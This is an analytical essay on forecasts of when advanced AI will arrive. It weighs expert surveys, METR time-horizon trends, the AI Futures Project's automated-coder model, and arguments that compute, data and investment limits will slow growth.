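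Part of any such delay comes from time passing. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and a 50% chance of arriving within six and a half years. After a year without AGI, the 50% date is still six and a half years away, so it has moved a year later even though the forecaster has learned nothing else. On this assumption, passing time accounts for about 12 of the 28 months by which the Metaculus date moved during 2025, and disappointing news accounts for the other 16.

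The same calculation makes the 2026 recovery look larger. By July 2026 the date was about 6.2 years away, slightly closer than the 6.5 years of January 2025. Forecasters had come to expect a longer wait and then a shorter one, and ended up roughly where they started. Quoting only half of this movement can therefore make AI seem to have either fallen short of their expectations or far exceeded them.

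### What repeated revisions imply

Researchers' forecast dates have moved earlier, which raises the question of whether they were too slow to change their minds. A rational forecaster cannot expect her own probability estimate to rise, because if she thought next year's evidence would on average make her more confident, she should be more confident today.

Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI is on a fast path, which would bring high-level machine intelligence by 2042, and a 70% chance that it is on a slow one, which would not. Next year's results will be strong with a probability of 80% on the fast path and 20% on the slow path. The total probability of strong results is

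0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

If they come, her estimate rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. If they don't, it falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 10%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 30%, which is what she believes now.

Now suppose she under-reacts, and strong results raise her estimate only a third of the way, to 41%, leaving it 22 percentage points too low. As she absorbs the evidence, her estimate will rise again, and an observer who knows her habit could predict that rise. A series of revisions in the same direction can therefore be a sign of under-reaction.

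Repeated revisions in the same direction are not a reliable sign that earlier forecasts were mistaken, because even perfectly rational forecasters can make them. For example, a forecaster might see a 20% chance each year that AI progress stalls for good, and expect high-level machine intelligence by 2042 if and only if the next three years pass without a stall. Their estimate of the chance of reaching it by 2042 would start at 51%, then rise to 64% after one year without a stall and 80% after two. Both revisions go the same way, but neither corrects a mistake, since a stall would have cut the estimate to zero. Someone who seriously feared a stall should therefore have moved their dates earlier each year that one didn't happen.

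The size of a revision is more informative than its direction. The 2022 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a smooth curve through those two points gives roughly 30% by 2042. By December 2024, the estimate for 2042 had risen to 50%. If a rational forecaster starts at 30%, the chance that their estimate ever reaches 50% is at most 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. If it were higher, the average of their possible future estimates would exceed 30%. The revision is therefore little evidence of irrationality. By comparison, the superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, so either something very unlikely happened or they had badly misjudged the odds.

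The longer record is also less one-sided than the recent moves. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a 2012–2013 poll in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence was between 2040 and 2050. The 2016 survey gave a later date, 2061. Müller and Bostrom asked different people and used a less demanding definition, so the two dates do not show that anyone became more pessimistic. Still, their poll, taken more than a decade ago, gave about the same date as the latest survey.

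The pattern since 2016 still looks somewhat like a delayed reaction. Between 2016 and 2022, developers trained GPT-3 and the computing power behind leading models grew enormously, yet the survey date moved by only one year. It then moved by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Averages can lag like this even when every individual is reasonable. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found that economists' average inflation forecasts adjust only gradually to news, as one would expect if the news reaches different people at different times. AI researchers also specialize, so someone working on robot arms in 2021 may have paid little attention to language models.

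Even if researchers did under-react, their next forecast date will not necessarily be earlier too. They may have fully corrected their mistake by December 2024, or even overcorrected. An earlier date also doesn't imply confidence in today's methods, since most respondents to a 2025 poll by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, doubted that scaling them up would produce AGI. The failed forecasts show that many experts underestimated the past growth that the descriptive claim is about. They support the continuation claim only to the extent that the same experts are still underestimating growth.

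### Other explanations for the shift

Changes in who AI Impacts surveyed seem unlikely to explain the full shift in dates. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion, and in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. The largest regional difference is also too small to explain the 13-year shift. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, so even going from a sample with none of them to one made up entirely of them would have moved the date by only 11 years. To explain the five-year move between 2023 and 2024, their share would have had to rise by about 45 percentage points.

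Changes in who chose to respond are harder to rule out, since the response rate has fallen in every round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm, but it was criticising the risk estimates, not the dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that only 10.3% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Another bias probably makes the forecast dates later. Portfolio notes that the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses, so their researchers are probably under-represented. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, as their bosses certainly do, the shift towards earlier dates looks smaller than it was.

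The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2023, people who gave probabilities for set years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while people who gave years for set probabilities put it 17 years away. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts used both framings in both years and weighted them equally, so framing cannot explain the shift. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. However, AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, and nobody has measured the effect.

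Researchers' forecasts did not become more alike between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that they were not copying one another. The error band around the average forecast narrowed, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample in 2023, not to convergence among individual predictions. Researchers also do not seem to feel much pressure to agree, since 56% said they differed from the typical AI researcher by a moderate amount or a lot.

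Publicity is the most credible of these explanations because it could have moved everyone's dates without making them more alike. The 2023 survey followed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely reported open letters about the dangers of AI. The next survey took place in the month OpenAI announced o3, when excitement about reasoning models was growing. The Metaculus date moved later over the following year, so a survey in late 2025 might well have produced a later date than 2042.

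Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 individual tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. General excitement should have brought nearly all of them forward, so this suggests that researchers were distinguishing between tasks. It also makes the 13-year shift in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence, which covers all tasks together, more surprising. Some of the contrast arises because distant dates have more room to move. Measured as waiting time, high-level machine intelligence went from 38 years away to 24, a fall of 37%. A task that was ten years away and moved one year earlier would have gone from ten years to eight, a fall of 20%, because a year also passed between the surveys. The remaining difference may be the effect of publicity, which can more easily sway an answer about all tasks at once than one about a task the respondent understands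 well.

AI Impacts could test several of these explanations by surveying its 2023 respondents again. If they now gave earlier dates, a changed sample could not be the reason. The survey could also ask which results changed their minds and what they thought of those results before the press coverage, which would help separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of publicity.

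## The view that the trends will hold or speed up

Some forecasters think that even the researchers' revised dates are far too late. They expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years and then to improve faster still. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has set out this view in the most detail. Its members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, left OpenAI over safety concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar expectations with less supporting reasoning.

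People who expect the trends to hold or speed up argue that AI has kept improving despite several predictions that it would stall, and that companies have already paid for much of the hardware needed for the next few years. They expect that if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at the present rate, AI systems will soon be able to complete whole research projects. These systems would then do AI research, which would speed up progress.

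### Predicted walls

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, and GPT-4 came out a year later. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and the next month OpenAI announced o3. Many people took GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025 as a sign that progress was slowing. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about three times as long as GPT-5's.

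Marcus's warning was largely about reliability, which is still a problem, and Sutskever's warning about pretraining may have been right. But whenever one source of improvement weakened, developers had another. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists four such sources: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more time to think, and better software around the model. In March 2025 he predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

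Predictions of a sudden leap have failed too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. They fell well short, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. Ajeya Cotra of METR, by contrast, underestimated progress. In January 2026 she extended the trend, allowed for some acceleration and predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months she revisited the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By September GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, which is her 80th percentile.

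A trend's survival is evidence that it will continue, but only moderately strong evidence. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for someone who knows nothing about a thing except its age:

chance of lasting another t years = age ÷ (age + t).

This rule gives a trend that has run for seven years a 78% chance of lasting two more. In 1960 it would have given the growth in airliners' speed a 75% chance of lasting another ten years, but the growth stopped. Forecasters who are more confident than the rule implies need a reason beyond the failure of past warnings.

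### From chips to automated research

One of their reasons is the spending already under way. Much of what the largest data-centre builders are spending in 2026 will supply computing power in 2027 and later. Even if investors lost interest tomorrow, developers would almost certainly have more computing power next year than they have now.

This keeps the trend going for perhaps two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow. Their early dates therefore depend on AI systems doing enough of the research to make up for the slowdown.

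On METR's latest figures, AI might be able to complete tasks as long as a six-month research project by early 2028. Such a project takes one person about 1,000 hours, 25 times as long as a working week. That is 4.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take about 17 months from September 2026. The date is for 50% success on METR's kind of task, so applying it to real research projects assumes that performance on METR's tasks transfers to them.

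The final step is a feedback loop in which AI improves the research that improves AI. The main evidence that this loop has begun is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

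### What the companies expect

Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had used this phrase for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, suggests it should be more precise, and explains why it is unlikely to come true. Early 2027 is now very close, and Claude has arguably met the standard in mathematics through its part in the Riemann proof, but it has done nothing comparable in most other fields.

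OpenAI's target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in October 2025 about building one. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company can sensibly aim for something it will probably miss.

Google's leaders have begun to talk in similar terms. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the feedback loop. Two weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected the loop to speed up the training and release of models further over the next year.

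### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project has published a more explicit calculation than any of the companies. Its model, first released in December 2025, predicts when a company will have an automated coder. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The original version starts from METR's time horizon. The forecasters estimate the current 80% horizon and how quickly it is doubling, then choose the horizon that an automated coder would need. They convert that required horizon into effective compute and project when the leading developer will have that much, allowing for its spending, researchers and help from AI.

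A simplified calculation shows how the forecast depends on its assumptions. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 12.1 doublings away, so at four months per doubling the automated coder would arrive in late 2029. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the 12.1 doublings would take 29 months, until spring 2028. On this assumption, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, in March 2029.

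People who expect doublings to get faster argue that someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills for a two-year one. This is reasonable, but METR's data are too noisy to show whether AI's horizons already grow this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that disagreement on this point can lead to "vastly different predictions".

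### The required horizon

Critics object that the horizon required for an automated coder is a guess, and the forecasters largely agree. In the same August update, they write that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. Kokotajlo cut his own estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Opus 4.6 thus brought his forecast forward both by raising the current horizon and by leading him to lower the required one.

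One reply is that exponential growth makes the predicted date fairly insensitive to the guess about the required horizon. At four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's change from three years to one moves the date by only about six months, and a tenfold error moves it by 13 months. This reply works only if horizon is roughly the right thing to measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A company with such a system could still need its engineers for other work.

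The forecasters' better reply is that they no longer rely on the horizon alone. Their preferred method now uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)).

In August, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The formula gives 21 months, or May 2028. The full model gives somewhat earlier dates because its doubling time also shrinks as AI automates more of the work.

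The required uplift is still a guess, but doubling it would add only about five months to the forecast. The current uplift affects the forecast much more. Kokotajlo set it at 2 after weighing very different estimates. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey had found an uplift of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

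The forecasters also tried a third method, using AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates from all three. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, but it is a weak reason because the same people chose the inputs each time. They write in the AI Futures Project's notes that they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

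### How *AI 2027* has held up

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, leading to superintelligence by the end of the year. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but by publication all of them had later medians. If these events don't happen in 2027, that would therefore count against the scenario more than against their forecasts.

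In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated the pace of each measure and found that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%.

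The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction one uses. Progress kept pace with a typical run of the authors' 2025 model but was only 66% as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is the right one for judging what they told the public.

A more favorable outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put events about one month behind the scenario in September 2025, but it covered only the earliest and easiest predictions.

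By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from a change of method, since they had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been wrong. They also found that some predictions for mid-2026 had clearly failed. China had not merged its AI projects into the national effort the scenario describes, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against their own agents.

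Uplift was much further behind schedule than the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. This was a serious miss because faster research drives the rest of the scenario. METR's report on Anthropic then suggested that uplift was ahead of schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up progress by an amount that the scenario does not reach until five months later.

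### How the medians moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

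In 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later, partly because of events and partly because they had improved their model, according to Asterisk. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The forecasters first moved their dates earlier again after METR revised its task suite and newer models continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder, which probably accounts for about a third of his 18-month move.

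Even in August the forecasters were very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guessed that his biggest difference from Kokotajlo, apart from the model's parameters, was in their intuitions about extrapolating coding agents' progress. He thought Kokotajlo's intuition was that this progress would lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while his own was that it would take longer.

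The November forecast is bolder than it looks in the table, because it concerns a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. This is a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland had expected it around 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

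METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues conclude from it that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

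When a model gives such a low probability to what happens, the model may be wrong, and discarding most of its simulations does not fix it. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. The observation may also be wrong. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were only 1.3 times, which would be much less at odds with the model. Even if the forecast moved in the right direction, it moved further than one uncertain estimate can justify. thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

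The step from automated research to general ability needs separate evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect general AI to take decades often argue that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from the outside world. METR's report does not address that argument, so they can accept the whole report and still doubt that automated research will lead to general ability.

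These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This assumption makes them clearer but harder to test, because if there were a pause in 2027, nobody could tell whether the dates were right. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, expects this problem to grow because politics increasingly affects how AI develops, and Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts about politics were mostly poor.

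### Ties to the laboratories

Many people who hold this view work at AI companies or know people who do. Company leaders gain from investors' excitement, and people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the *AI 2027* timelines but is not part of the AI Futures Project, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected (FutureSearch, 2025).

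The AI Futures Project gives company researchers' predictions some weight, but not much. Some of these researchers expect an automated coder by 2029, which is at least slight evidence for it, since there would be good reason to doubt it if none of them did. Todd's scoring of the past 18 months also suggests that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18. But an error of up to a factor of three would matter a great deal for a date several years away.

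Several people close to the AI companies have predicted too little progress, so closeness does not always make forecasts too hasty. Cotra's forecast was too low, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Kokotajlo no longer works for an AI company and wants the industry to pause, so a financial motive does not explain the dates he predicts, but campaigners for a pause have their own reasons to find the matter urgent.

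Motives matter less when outsiders can check the data. OpenAI has published more about its internal work than Anthropic has. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

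## The view that growth will slow

Forecasters who expect a slowdown mostly accept the figures for past progress. They argue that AI improved quickly because developers kept multiplying their spending, electricity and chips, and that nobody can keep doing so at that rate for long. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, adds that each further gain takes more compute than the last. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online question session held in February, he guessed that scaling would matter perhaps half as much in future, and he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

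### Electricity, chips and memory

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach Epoch's figure in spring 2029, so on this estimate the trend could continue for only two or three more years.

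Sevilla and colleagues expected a single data-centre campus to draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030. The largest now draws almost 1 gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors, and its hardware would cost $200 billion. Developers can get past the limit for one campus by training a model across several, but they still have to build every campus. Edelman and Ho, also of Epoch, argued in 2025 that bigger projects take longer to plan and build, and that this slows growth even when funding is available.

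Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold, so the share of the world's chips used by the largest training runs has doubled every year. This cannot go on indefinitely, but it can go on for a while. Training Grok 4 used only about 0.25% of the computing that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could do in a year. If that share keeps doubling every year, a single run would not need 10% of the world's yearly capacity until late 2030.

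Memory is a nearer problem. AI chips need a special, fast kind of memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large amounts. In December 2025, Micron said it had already sold all it would make in 2026, and that its new factory in Idaho would not start production until mid-2027.

New hardware also arrives in steps. A very large model runs efficiently only if it fits in the memory of a group of tightly connected chips. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts that Google's Ironwood chips will let Google and Anthropic take the next step in late 2026 or early 2027. Developers who rely on Nvidia may have to wait for a system that won't be available in sufficient numbers until late 2028 or 2029. A year without growth could be a gap between hardware generations rather than the start of a lasting slowdown.

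### Investors' money

If capital spending by the four largest data-centre builders keeps growing about 70% a year, it will pass $2 trillion in 2028 and reach about $6 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of today's US GDP. Unless AI makes the economy far larger by then, spending growth has to slow before 2030.

Gary Marcus thinks investors are already giving up. On 13 November he noted that share prices had fallen over six months by 29% at Nvidia, 35% at Oracle and 54% at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. He also cited reports that banks were selling AI loans and that the Claude 5.5 models had cost $10 billion to develop. Nvidia had lent to or invested in many of its customers, and an interim successor had just replaced its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Marcus warned that the successor might stop supporting weaker companies and that Anthropic's share sale could be at risk.

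Events in the following weeks weakened Marcus's case. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang, and Newsroom America described Anthropic's share sale as a "blockbuster". Marcus had also written that Anthropic's only profitable quarter depended on heavy subsidies from Elon Musk, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, credits the company with two profitable quarters in a row. Still, the episode showed how much of the industry depends on one supplier's willingness to finance its customers. Most of the hardware for 2027 is already on order, so a loss of confidence late in 2026 would reduce computing power mainly in 2028.

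### Training data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide the increase evenly between larger models and more text, the text they need grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. It would reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2028, which is within Epoch's range.

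Developers can train on the same text more than once, pay experts to write more, or have models generate more. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that the leading companies spend several billion dollars a year on human-made data. Replacing forum arguments with mathematicians' worked proofs improves a model, but a developer can make that replacement only once. Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage because the model produces its own attempts. A lack of text is therefore likely to limit pretraining, but the view that growth will slow needs other arguments for later stages of training.

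### Falling returns on compute

Ord's objection to pretraining concerns what developers get for their money. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This corresponds to

error ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Even with fivefold growth every year, a million-fold increase takes almost nine years. But prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness, which weakens this argument. Small reductions in that error have accompanied very large gains in what models can do, and METR's time horizons grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

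Ord's argument about reinforcement learning is stronger. During pretraining, a model learns something from every token. During reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training at first because developers started from almost nothing. In October 2025 Ord estimated that they had already increased the compute for it about a million-fold while no more than doubling that total cost. They can't repeat this, because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by only 9% when it starts at 1% of the total, but 5.5-fold when it starts at half.

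In February, Ord thought there was room for about one more tenfold increase. *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicts that the boost will fade in 2026 or 2027.

Giving models more time to think also has diminishing returns, and users pay for the extra computation on every question. When OpenAI's o3 used 172 times as much compute on the ARC-AGI puzzles, its score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%, which roughly halved its errors. Ord points out in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that scores on a benchmark that ignores cost may keep rising while each success becomes unaffordable.

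METR has tried to measure this directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked six models to speed up training for a small language model, a process volunteers had already made 33 times faster. People spend about $2,500 for each further 1% gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so on this problem even the best agents were better value than people only on small budgets. However, the test covered only one heavily optimised problem and did not include the newest models.

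The cost of the AI agents that OpenAI's researchers use cannot keep growing at its present rate. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. Another year at that pace would take the median to nearly $800,000 a day.

### How a compute slowdown would affect time horizons

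Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the general argument into dates. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute available for experiments. If both kinds of compute grow together, then

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

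Growth here means the slope on a logarithmic chart. If the slope for compute halves, the slope for the time horizon halves too, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so the differences between them should come from compute alone. Each doubling of training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%, and this rate held roughly steady over a 10,000-fold range of compute. The gains shrank somewhat at the top of that range, which would make a slowdown worse.

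If spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth drops off around 2028, AI is estimated to reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80% success, the estimated delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

Some of these dates have already proved too late. At the seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues started from, models would have reached a one-week horizon in about mid-2028. Their main forecast put this two years later, and a version that allows for the flattening put it seven years later. GPT-6 Astra reached a one-week horizon in September 2026. Horizons have grown faster than compute alone would imply, probably because of reinforcement learning, so the ratio between the two is less stable than their model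 requires. This undermines the dates more than the direction of the argument, because a developer with less new compute will still improve its models more slowly than it otherwise would.

The most important assumption is that researchers are not a bottleneck, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that counts researchers, and halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by 45%. Their formula implies that if compute growth fell from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold, the research workforce would have to grow about eightfold a year to make up for the loss, compared with 1.6-fold at OpenAI recently. People can't supply that much labour, but AI agents might. For each OpenAI researcher, agents now work 5.7 working days per day, up from half a working day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%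 коротких исследовательских задач*. An agent's day is worth much less than a researcher's, and whether a compute slowdown would matter depends largely on how much less.

### What a fitted curve can show

Forecasters who extend METR's chart have to choose a type of curve. Let H be the time horizon, H₀ its present value and t the number of months from now. The three usual choices are:

- Exponential: H = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ d), where d is a constant doubling time.
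- Logistic: H = K ÷ (1 + (K ÷ H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t ÷ d)). This begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling, K.
- Faster than exponential: H = H₀ × (T ÷ (T − t))^k. The doubling time keeps shrinking, and the horizon becomes infinite after T months.

A logistic curve grows at the exponential rate multiplied by (1 − H ÷ K), so at a tenth of its ceiling it grows only 10% more slowly than an exponential. If the exponential's doubling time, d, is 3.6 months, the logistic curve's would be 4 months at that point, and the difference would be far too small to see in METR's data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the usual uncertainty as a factor of two in both directions, and other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

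The table shows one curve of each type, all passing through 40 hours in November 2026. The exponential has a doubling time d of 3.6 months. The logistic has the same d and a ceiling of 100 hours. The third curve becomes infinite in November 2031 (T = 60, k = 13).

| Date and model | METR's estimate | Exponential | Logistic | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, o1 | About 40 minutes | 29 minutes | 47 minutes | 35 minutes |
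| August 2025, GPT-5 | 3.6 hours (2–8) | 2.2 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | 4.0 hours | 6.2 hours | 3.7 hours |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5–66) | 7.1 hours | 10.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| December 2028 | – | 4,900 hours | 99 hours | 44,000 hours |

All three curves stay within METR's intervals for the past, but their projections for the end of 2028 range from two and a half weeks of work to 22 years. The logistic curve is closest to METR's central estimates, but an exponential with a doubling time of 4.3 months fits about as well, so the logistic curve's fit is not evidence of a ceiling at 100 hours. Because the past data don't show which curve is right, anyone who prefers one needs a reason from outside the chart, such as a limit on chips or a belief that AI will automate research.

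Even among exponentials, the doubling time matters enormously. There are 25 months from November 2026 to the end of 2028:

- At 3.6 months per doubling, 40 × 2^(25 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 4,900 hours, or about two and a half working years.
- At 7 months per doubling, 40 × 2^(25 ÷ 7) ≈ 475 hours, or nearly three working months.

An error in the starting point affects the forecast less. If the true horizon today were 20 hours instead of 40, the faster line would reach each later milestone only 3.6 months later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about METR's own projections, and adds that limits on compute will probably slow the growth somewhat.

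The doubling time would rise to roughly seven months if AI spending stopped growing faster than the economy but algorithms kept improving as before. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a sympathetic but critical reply to Ord, estimates that effective compute would then grow tenfold every 1.6 years, from yearly gains of 3 times from algorithms and 1.4 times from better hardware. Effective compute has lately grown about 15-fold a year, assuming the same threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Its growth on a logarithmic scale would therefore fall by almost half, lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to 6.8.

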